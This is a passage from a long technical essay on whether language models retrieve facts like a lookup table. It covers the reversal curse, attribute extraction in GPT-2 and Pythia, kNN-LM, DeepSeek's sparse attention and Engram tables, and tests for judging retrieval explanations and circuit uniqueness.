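Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. The failure persisted with other settings, a smaller GPT-3, Llama models and a dataset more than ten times larger. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, didn't help.

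GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. The influence studies described earlier also support this finding, since a passage with the phrases in the wrong order had almost no influence on an answer.

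Models trained in the usual way still show the effect, though changes in training can reduce it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists it as a representative failure, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports accuracy near 0% in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data, so the architecture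 doesn't make the failure inevitable.

People who think of the weights as a key-value store reply that such a store would produce the reversal curse. Multiplying an outer-product memory W = vkᵀ by k retrieves v, but retrieving k from v requires the transpose Wᵀ, which the network never uses when answering a question. The reverse fact would need another entry, kvᵀ, and training on "A is B" does not push the model to add one. Similarly, a printed telephone directory is sorted by name, so it is little use to someone who has only the number. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that ROME's edits are directional, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

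Under this reply, entries can still be one-way, but only if we give up the idea that any sufficient cue can retrieve them. The reply also isn't evidence for separate entries over shared weights, because a matrix that blends thousands of pairs, with no slot for any of them, is just as one-directional as one that stores a single pair.

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether models that overcome the curse have learned a single fact or two. One cure shows a model each passage twice, first with some words blanked out and then complete, and trains it to predict the complete version. Another uses a BERT-type model, which learns by filling in blanks. These are the scores on reversed questions, with facts the models had seen in one order only:

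| Test | Blanked copy first | BERT-type model | Either method, if the needed name is never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations, models trained from scratch | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 16.7% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 45.0% | 86.4% | 0% |

The last column suggests that these methods work because they also train the model to predict the first name from what follows it. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP neurons' activity for "A is B" and its reverse. The two patterns were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, and a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

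That goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The researchers recorded each pattern just before the model produced an answer, and the answers were different names, so the patterns would probably differ even if both drew on one shared fact. They used cosine distance, which can mislead, and they acknowledge that a nonlinear link between the two directions remains possible. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead explains the curse as a failure of binding. It argues that transformers must lack some bias that would help them learn that such statements reverse, since web text contains more than enough examples to learn this from.

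Not every statement can be reversed. "Rex is a dog" doesn't make Rex the answer to "What is a dog?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a fair test has to specify the valid inverse of each relation.

### Recall as a gathering of attributes

Causal tracing shows which vectors matter but not how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly, and blocked the final position from attending to chosen tokens, a few layers at a time. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention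 to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

They next examined the information held at the subject's last token. At each layer, they converted that token's representation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". When they used the average of the subject's starting vectors instead, only 4% of the tokens were related in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. Most of the increase between the starting vectors and the upper layers came from the early MLP layers.

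During recall, early MLP layers first add many attributes to the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves from the rest of the question to the final token, where attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation. The researchers saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. Many of these heads also store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the knowledge isn't confined to MLP layers.

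When a prompt names the subject first, the subject's attributes gather before the model has processed the words that specify which one is wanted. The early layers can't be fetching a record for "Beats Music, owner", because "owned by" comes later. They behave more as if they were looking up Beats Music and retrieving its attributes together. This favours entries organised by subject, if there are entries at all, over one record per fact.

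### Several weak contributions to one answer

Extracting a fact also involves several components rather than a single lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) measured how much each component raised the score of each possible answer, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes. Relation heads attend to words such as "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of answers of the right type.

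Made-up scores for "The Colosseum is in the country of" show how this can produce the right answer:

| Candidate | From "Colosseum" | From "country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Italy has the highest total although it comes first in neither column. The toy construction for capitals works in the same way, since only "Paris" received support from both "France" and "capital". But here the researchers found the pattern in a model trained on ordinary text.

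Subject heads can promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them raises the score of "basketball". We would not expect this from a record that matched the whole question. The sum also explains why wrong answers tend to be either other facts about the subject or answers of the right type for someone else, since both kinds rank highly in the model's output. Chughtai and colleagues caution that relation heads seem to depend more on the subject in larger models, and their prompts were short and written by hand.

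This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a single record containing the subject, relation and answer together. It doesn't show how the model adds the subject's attributes to the subject's last token, the step that most resembles a lookup.

### An attempt to decode the lookup

A team at Google DeepMind tried to work out that step neuron by neuron. They had the model name which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, a task that requires almost no inference. In Pythia-2.8B, the first two attention layers bring the parts of a name together on its last token. Five MLP layers then turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation from which a simple linear test can read "basketball". When the team separated these five layers from the rest of the model, the layers still produced the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

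This part of the network clearly functions as a lookup table, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport. But the team couldn't find the entries. No single layer did the lookup, and no identifiable group of neurons stored the entry for a given athlete.

They tested the idea that early layers give each full name a code almost unrelated to any other, and that later layers match each code to a sport. If the early layers only assigned codes, the sport shouldn't become easier to read until the matching began. But it became steadily easier to read through the early layers, which rules out a clean division into two stages. After six to seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on a complete account.

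Their explanation is that memorised facts have little structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone guess that George Brett played baseball, so training doesn't favour a tidy arrangement over a tangled one that works equally well. The modular addition network could be interpreted because its task had a rule. The team trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew every item they contained.

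Separate records could exist even though the team didn't find them. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, far more than the 1,500 facts the team used to study them, and those neurons are also used for everything else the model has learned. But one neuron per athlete would have been easy to spot, so the results are strong evidence against a layout that simple.

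## What happens when real search or a real lookup table is built in?

The Google DeepMind team couldn't find separate entries for athletes in an ordinary model, but engineers can build models that have such entries. These models help test whether ordinary transformers already use retrieval. If part of a transformer works by retrieval, replacing that part with real retrieval should barely hurt performance. If adding retrieval improves a model, the original model must have lacked retrieval or done it badly. The results are harder to interpret when training continues after the change, because the rest of the network can adapt to the new part.

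### Attention to a selected few tokens

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced full attention in one of its large models with a search for relevant tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In each layer, a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

score(t, s) = w₁ max(0, q₁·k) + w₂ max(0, q₂·k) + …

The vector k comes from the earlier token, and the q's and the weights w come from the current one. The layer then runs ordinary attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token prompt.

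Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5. A token with dot products of 3 and −2 scores 3, and a token with dot products of 2 and 4 scores 4, so the second ranks higher. With weights of 1 and 0, the first would rank higher. The weights change with the current token, so the indexer has no fixed measure of distance.

The indexer learned what to select by imitating full attention. DeepSeek froze an existing model and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to match the model's own attention, summed over all the heads in a layer. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, while the indexer kept learning to match the attention among the selected tokens.

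The finished model did about as well as its predecessor on both short and long tasks, and users rated the two almost equally in blind comparisons. On an independent test of reasoning over long documents, it scored four points higher. A transformer can therefore work well when each layer reads only a small selection from a long prompt. This is weaker evidence about the original model, because it had 944 billion tokens of further training to adapt. When RetrievalAttention limited a model to 100 keys without retraining it, the model's score on the hardest retrieval task fell by half.

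The indexer also still scores every earlier token, though with less computation. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that much of this work is repeated. In a model with 30 billion parameters, neighbouring layers selected 70% to 100% of the same tokens. They removed three quarters of the indexers and let those layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, with negligible loss of quality. They had to choose carefully which indexers to keep, because removing them at regular intervals did more damage. Most layers therefore don't need their own search for relevant tokens, though each still weights the selected tokens in its own way. A later DeepSeek model also reuses selections across layers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

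### What each query needs from the cache

A model could also manage with few tokens if the same few mattered to every query, and it would then hardly need to search. *RefineKV* (Lian, Zhai and Liu, November 2026) tested this by counting how many KV cache entries each query needed to cover 90% of its attention weight. On average, a query needed 17.6% of the entries, but 96.4% of them were needed by at least one query.

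Part of this spread could arise because each query attends to the tokens just before it, and those tokens change as the text goes on. Lian and colleagues therefore left out the latest 64 tokens for each query, and a large gap remained. Methods that keep one fixed set of entries for all later queries also predicted text clearly worse than a method that chose the best entries for each query.

This is good evidence that attention is selective as a search is, with different queries drawing on different items. However, 17.6% is a lot to return for one query (1,760 tokens from a prompt of 10,000). In the RetrievalAttention measurements, the top 1% of tokens carried about as much weight, so the share also varies with the model and the text.

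To speed up attention, Lian and colleagues divide the cache into blocks of consecutive tokens and replace a block with its average key and value unless the current query needs the detail. That depends on how much the scores within the block differ and on the block's share of the attention. As with the indexer, closeness between the stored vectors does not determine the result.

### Searching the training text

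The systems described so far search the prompt. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) instead gave a trained transformer a real nearest-neighbour search over its training text. The resulting system is called kNN-LM, short for k-nearest-neighbour language model.

To build the datastore, they ran the model over all 103 million tokens of its training text. At each position they saved a key, which was the representation just before the last MLP layer, and a value, which was the token that came next. Given a new text with representation f, the system finds the 1,024 keys closest to f in straight-line distance. Each neighbour with key k gets a weight in proportion to

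exp(−|f − k|²)

The system adds up the weights of neighbours with the same next token and rescales the totals into probabilities. It then mixes these with the model's own prediction:

p = λ p(search) + (1 − λ) p(model)

A λ of 0.25 worked best on this text. The search is a Gaussian kernel average over training examples, which is close to what a network already does under the training-example view. If the network already did this well, adding the search should have changed little.

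The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The first two rows use a different test set from the last three.

| Text used for training | Text searched | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 103 million tokens | none | 18.65 |
| 103 million tokens | the same text | 16.12 |
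| 100 million tokens | none | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | none | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

Letting a model search the text it was trained on reduced its perplexity by 2.5, and searching a large collection worked better than training on it. A similar search over earlier parts of the same document reduced perplexity by only about 0.4, and Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this is because attention already retrieves that information. If an added search helps less when the model already does the same thing, these results imply that a transformer searches its prompt fairly well and its training text poorly.

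The search helped most with names, facts and near-copies of training sentences. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team organised by Joseph Warbrick and broke off after "a significant impact on the". The model assigned a probability of 12% to the right next word, "development". The search found a training sentence about Warbrick's lasting impact and gave it 99.8% of the weight, leaving almost none for other training sentences with "impact on the".

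Two controls help to explain the gain. Mixing in a model that predicts from exact matches of the last few words improved perplexity by only 0.2, so the learned representations mattered. The researchers also trained a transformer until it predicted every token of the training text perfectly. Mixing in its predictions improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the search on the same test, so memorising the training text in the weights did not replace searching it.

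### How much of the gain comes from the neighbours

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of kNN-LM's improvement doesn't require retrieval. kNN-LM uses a slightly earlier representation than the ordinary output step does, and compares it with thousands of stored vectors per token instead of one. To separate these two differences, the researchers trained a second output step on the earlier representation, with one vector per token and no datastore.

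The base model had a perplexity of 21.75. The second output step lowered it to 20.35, and the full search lowered it to 19.10. Just over half of the gain therefore came from combining predictions made from two different representations. Using the dot product instead of distance made almost no difference (19.10 and 19.17).

An exact search for the nearest neighbours also did worse than the usual approximate search, which misses some of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that these errors stop the system from relying too much on particular examples. If so, the method's success does not depend on finding the true nearest neighbours.

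Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether better prediction leads to better answers in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. They gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters two datastores to search, one of general text and one of mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind. On tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, searching a datastore usually helped a little.

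Adding the search mostly failed to help with reasoning. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B scored 14.8% alone, 12.1% when it searched the general text and 13.5% when it searched the textbooks. One two-part question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The two facts were in separate paragraphs, and the search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* whether or not they had been in *Twin Peaks*. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours, Llama 3 8B's score on two-part questions rose from 25% to only 50%.

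The result fits the view that reasoning takes more than finding similar text, but kNN-LM's design exaggerates the contrast. kNN-LM adds retrieved information to the output probabilities after the last layer, so no layer can combine one retrieved fact with another.

### Search in the middle of the network

*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) added search to the ninth layer of a 12-layer transformer, so later layers could use the results. Each head in that layer could search the keys of many thousands of earlier tokens in the same document. It retrieved roughly the 32 best matches for its query, applied attention to them, and mixed the result with the output of ordinary attention to recent text. A learned setting for each head controlled the mixture.

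The researchers normalised queries and keys, which makes the layer a closer match to textbook nearest-neighbour search than ordinary attention is. Over the course of training, most heads in the layer came to rely almost entirely on the memory. These are the perplexities per token:

| Type of text | Recent text only | Memory of 8,000 tokens | Memory of 65,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 2.67 | 2.37 | 2.31 |
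| Computer code | 2.26 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| Books | 12.34 | 11.93 | 11.62 |
| Long web pages | 15.38 | 14.04 | 14.04 |

The gain from a larger memory was greatest for code, where a program may use a function defined many pages earlier. In formal proofs, the model used the memory to look up the definitions of lemmas. Less accurate search methods did not noticeably reduce quality. Wu and colleagues show that one layer can make good use of a few dozen close matches, but they trained the model with the search built in, and the memory held the current document rather than learned facts.

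### A table addressed by exact words

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, which adds a real lookup table for learned knowledge. The researchers, from DeepSeek and Peking University, put Engram in layers 2 and 15 of their 30-layer main model.

Suppose the text is "Diana, Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. At "Wales", the module takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales", ignoring differences such as capital letters. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function assigns each input a fixed but arbitrary number. Each number selects a row in a separate table, and the module joins the 16 rows into one vector. "Prince of Wales" would select the same rows for "of Wales" but unrelated rows for the three-word phrase. Two different sequences can select the same row in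 one table, but they will almost certainly select different rows in the others.

Training sets the numbers in the rows. Because a row is the same in every context, the module also needs a way to ignore it where it doesn't fit. It computes a key k and a value v from the joined rows, and combines the key with the current representation h:

gate = σ(h·k/√d)

The module first scales both vectors to a standard size, and the function σ turns their dot product into a gate value between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies v by the gate, applies a minor smoothing step across neighbouring tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream. Similarity search also uses a dot product, but the gate uses it only to scale an item that the hash functions have already picked.

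### The matched comparison

A larger model usually does better, so Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token the same with and without the table. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters are idle on any given token. They moved some of these idle parameters from the experts into the table. At both sizes they tried, 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the model did best with 20% to 25% of the idle parameters in the table. Moving about 60% gave roughly the same error as having no table, and moving more made the model worse than the baseline.

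They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer, and the other had 55 plus a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
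| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points. The paper's abstract gives it as 3.4, which is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The largest gain in this selection, 5.0 points, is on reasoning, and the trivia scores hardly changed. This pattern is the reverse of what Geng and colleagues found for kNN-LM, and a memory for facts does not seem to explain it.

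Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves the early layers from piecing together common phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. To test this, they recorded which named people, places and organisations had similar representations at each layer of the two models. The pattern in layer 5 of the model with the table was closest to that in about layer 12 of the baseline. When they applied the output step to intermediate layers, the model with the table also approached its final prediction at earlier layers than the baseline did.

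The comparison of layers used names, which the table should help with most, so the gap of seven layers may not hold for other text. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table helped most in layer 2 and less in deeper layers, which is further evidence that the table replaces work done by early layers.

### Switching the memory off

In section 6.3 of the paper, the researchers set the table's output to zero in the finished model. The model then kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading test whose answers depend on a supplied text. It relied on the table to recall facts and mainly on attention to read from the prompt.

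This is compatible with the matched comparison, where having the table raised the TriviaQA score by only two points, because the baseline had learned nearly as many of these facts without any table. When a model has a table, training apparently puts the facts there instead of in the experts. The drop also overstates how much the table holds, because the later layers never had to work without it during training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, so they concentrate on the two kinds of task with the clearest results.

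DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model released on 10 September, already includes Engram (DeepSeek, 2026). Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Gate Decide* that Engram's tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the stored model. Setting the tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA score by 36.8 points, more than two thirds of its original score. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

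Chen and colleagues also recorded the gates. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of the rare word "Pianoplayers". The lookup is fixed, but the model computes each time how much to use the retrieved row, so the same row could matter in one sentence and hardly at all in another. The gates for the "a good" row, for example, were far more open in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

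Rows like these come closer to separate records than anything researchers have found in ordinary weights. According to *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a model with 0.7 billion parameters could even use a table from a much larger model. But different sequences may share a row, so *EngramEdit* (2026) edits facts without changing the tables. It stores each correction under the exact sequence of tokens and adds it to the output whenever that sequence appears, so an edit doesn't affect other sequences that use the same rows.

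### Do ordinary transformers simulate lookup?

Cheng and colleagues claim that ordinary transformers have no lookup operation and must "simulate retrieval through computation". They cite an earlier study of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the representation at "Wales" stood for the country. It stood for the title by the fourth and fifth layers, and for Diana only in the sixth. A lookup table could in principle supply the same information in one step.

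The experiments support the claim that early layers do a job that a table can do, but they don't show that those layers work by looking things up. The word "simulate" implies that an ordinary transformer produces the result of a lookup without performing one. On this reading, the MLP layers serve as a memory, as the key-value account holds, but they work more as supporters of the computation view describe.

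Not every model benefits from a lookup table. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, trained two language models with a similar table, and in both the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the model's error by less than 0.001. Most layers in these models already mix each token with the three before it, which may have made a table of short phrases redundant. A software mistake also caused the attention matrices to be trained with a different method from the one intended, and Vollmer treats every conclusion about the design as conditional on that.

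Where Engram helps, this is evidence for exact lookup, not similarity search. A row's address depends only on the exact tokens, so "toothache" and "tooth pain" have unrelated rows despite their similar meanings. If the two rows contain similar vectors, training produced each one separately. Results from kNN-LM suggested that similarity mattered more, since exact word matches improved it little and learned similarity improved it a lot. But kNN-LM mixed its matches into the final prediction, while Engram passes what it retrieves to later layers, which can compute how phrases relate.

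*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) computes the table address from the model's representations instead of the tokens. It transforms a representation, turns each number in the result into a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if not, treats short groups of these digits as symbols, and looks up sequences of two or three symbols. The lookup is still exact, but two different phrases can share rows if their representations produce the same symbol sequences. In models with about 2 billion parameters, Lngram scored 0.62 points higher than Engram on average over five tests, and 1.41 points higher than a model with no table. Engram, whose addresses depend on exact tokens alone, therefore achieved more than half of the total gain.

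## When does retrieval explain a model, and when does it only rename what the model does?

Multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the vector's dot product with each row of the matrix. Nearly every step of a transformer contains such a multiplication, so one can always call the rows stored keys and the results match scores. The same labels can be applied to programs that nobody would describe as search. To convert 20 °C to Fahrenheit, one can take the dot product of (20, 1) with (1.8, 32), which gives 68. Calling (1.8, 32) a key and 68 its match score with the query (20, 1) would not help explain the conversion.

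In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes a similar complaint about describing language models as pattern-matching engines. Kelly accepts that the phrase fits their training objective, but objects that it leaves out the representations and procedures that training produces. In the same way, "gravity acting on water" describes every river without explaining why a particular river takes the course it does.

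### A whole model written as lookups

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, put the retrieval vocabulary to practical use. They write attention and MLP layers in one form:

output = φ(S)U

S holds the scores from comparing the input with the keys, φ turns these scores into weights, and U holds the values. In attention, φ is the softmax and each entry is a token. In an MLP layer, φ is the activation function and each entry is a neuron, as in Geva and colleagues' account.

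Their method, UNPACK, uses this form to trace a prediction back to the input. It runs the model once and fixes every weight φ(S) at its value from that run. It then divides the predicted token's score among the components that contributed to it. It passes each component's share to the entries that component drew on, then to the earlier components that produced those entries' scores and values, and so on back to the input tokens.

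The researchers checked the results in three ways. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared UNPACK's estimates of how strongly each component affects later ones with the damage from cutting those connections. The rank correlations within layers averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. In GPT-2, they used sentences that introduce two people, say Alice and Bob, and break off as Bob is handing someone a drink, so the next word should be "Alice". Earlier interventions had established which kinds of head affect the queries, keys or values of others in this task. UNPACK recovered three of these connections, each in at least 95% of cases. Finally, on all 300 test sentences, blanking out the tokens that UNPACK ranked highest did more damage to the prediction than blanking out those it ranked lowest. An existing method did almost as well on this check.

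UNPACK shows that the lookup form is useful for tracing a computation. But because UNPACK keeps the weights fixed, it doesn't show how they would change with a different input. For example, if a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 10 and 4, the weights are 88% and 12%, and the output is 9.3, of which the first token contributes 8.8. With fixed weights, removing that token would leave 0.5. In the real head, the softmax would give all the weight to the other token, and the output would be 4.

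Chen, Plaat and van Stein therefore distinguish a component's contribution from its causal effect. Heads in GPT-2's first layer got high credit on the sentences about Alice and Bob, but also on control sentences in which no name was repeated. Their credit does little to explain why the model chose "Alice". By contrast, components in layers 2 to 6 that had been identified as important in earlier interventions appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. This comparison needs a suitable control prompt, which some tasks don't have.

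### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights alone are even less reliable. When the researchers divided credit by attention weight only, the first token of the prompt, an attention sink, got 29% of the positive credit on the sentences about names and ranked first in 32% of them. When they also counted what each token's value vector contributed to the output, the first token's share fell to 19% and it never ranked first.

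In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that the weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so finding different weights for one input while leaving the rest of the model unchanged doesn't show that the learned weights are arbitrary. They added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

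Both papers studied older recurrent networks with an attention layer, so their measurements don't carry over directly to transformers. In either kind of network, though, an attention weight shows how much of a value was passed on, not how much the answer depended on it. Kamath and colleagues' experiments on concordance heads are stronger evidence because they changed features inside the queries and recorded whether the answer changed.

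### A perfect reconstruction of one output

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, also freezes a model's selections and gets a far more exact result. Golden holds the attention weights, activation gates and normalisation factors at their values for one text, which makes the rest of the model linear, and can then calculate one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This works in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

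One could call every row of these matrices a key and describe the prediction as a set of matches without losing accuracy. However, the matrices are valid only for the text that produced them, so Golden has to recalculate them for every new text. In the same way, x² equals 3x at x = 3, but at x = 4 the same linear map gives 12 instead of 16.

For any nonzero input vector x and any output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² is a linear map that turns x into exactly y. This is true even if the network is untrained or y is made of random numbers. A perfect reconstruction of one output is therefore no evidence about how the model would treat another input. The dual form of a linear layer is exact for every input, but it also holds regardless of how the layer came to be useful.

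Golden's matrices contain more information than an arbitrary map because they come from the model's own operations. In three pilot examples, Golden calculated matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied them inside models that were continuing unrelated sentences. The models then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, even in a sentence about a trip to New York. These examples are better evidence than the tiny error because they test the matrices on new text.

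### Four tests of a retrieval explanation

An explanation in terms of retrieval adds something to the lookup form if it passes four tests:

1. It names the store, the keys, the matching rule and the returned content in advance.
2. Changing a key changes what the component returns, in the way the matching rule predicts.
3. It predicts errors, such as confusion between similar items.
4. It predicts the outputs for new inputs better than a rival explanation.

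A small invented case shows how the tests work. A network has learned that parcels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg cost £3, £5, £7 and £9 to send, and it gets all four prices right. There are three possible explanations:

- **Nearest parcel:** the network stores the four parcels and returns the price of the one closest in weight.
- **Formula:** it doubles the weight and adds 1.
- **Thresholds:** it starts at £3 and adds £2 when the weight passes 1.5 kg, again at 2.5 kg and again at 3.5 kg.

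All three explanations fit the form φ(S)U. A sharp attention head over four entries can find the nearest parcel, one neuron and a constant can compute the formula, and three neurons can apply the thresholds. We therefore can't use the form to determine which explanation is right.

The nearest-parcel explanation passes the first test. The store is the list of four parcels, each key is a weight, the matching rule picks the smallest difference, and the returned content is a price. We can now compare its predictions with those of its rivals:

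| Parcel | Nearest parcel | Formula | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | £7 | £7 | £7 |
| 2.6 kg | £7 | £6.20 | £7 |
| 6 kg | £9 | £13 | £9 |

If the post office uses the formula and the network answers £7 for 2.6 kg and £9 for 6 kg, both answers are wrong. The nearest-parcel explanation predicted these errors, so it passes the third test and predicts the network's answers on new inputs better than the formula does. But it predicts the same price as the thresholds at every weight, so testing more parcels can't distinguish those two explanations.

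We can tell them apart by changing a key. Say we find the number that seems to be the key of the 3 kg parcel and change it to 3.6. If the network compares a parcel's weight with stored keys, this key should now be the closest match for parcels between 2.8 and 3.8 kg, rather than between 2.5 and 3.5 kg. The price of a 2.6 kg parcel should fall from £7 to £5, and that of a 3.7 kg parcel from £9 to £7. The prices at 3 and 4 kg should stay the same. In the threshold network, changing one number can't produce this combination of results, because the two boundaries are independent. If all these predictions hold, the network has passed the second test and we have good reason to say that it retrieves prices.

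### Switching a part off is not the same as changing its content

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group of neurons can look like a store without holding the relevant items. Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions, each offering a choice between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions.

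When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activity with the values they had on other capital questions, the model's answers hardly changed. The activity was nearly constant across the questions, so there was no sign that the neurons stored individual capitals. They supported the answer in some general way, perhaps by providing a steady signal that later layers needed. To test for retrieval, researchers should therefore swap in another item's key or value and predict the new answer, as Prakash and colleagues did when they made Llama 3 70B answer "beer".

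### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce it. If one researcher names a set of neurons as the store the model retrieves from, another may find a different set that fits equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many different explanations can fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, which assigned different logic gates to its neurons. Enlarging the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.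 The number fell when a network learned several tasks at once, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks.

Language models have this problem too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that could choose the right name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit got every example right with all other connections set to zero. The search penalised overlap, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary search would give such different results.

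One reply is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Their method selected different connections depending on how common the tokens were in the training data. However, connections selected for only one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as with their own. A core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

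The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table, depending on a cue. Using the method, they found that the circuits for the two tasks differed in both structure and function. The method can therefore distinguish a search of the prompt from a lookup in the weights, at least in small networks that learned to do both.

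This reply doesn't cover every case, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own alternative circuits weren't interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues discuss another reply, that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct one answer, but it doesn't show that a particular set of neurons is the only place where a fact is stored.

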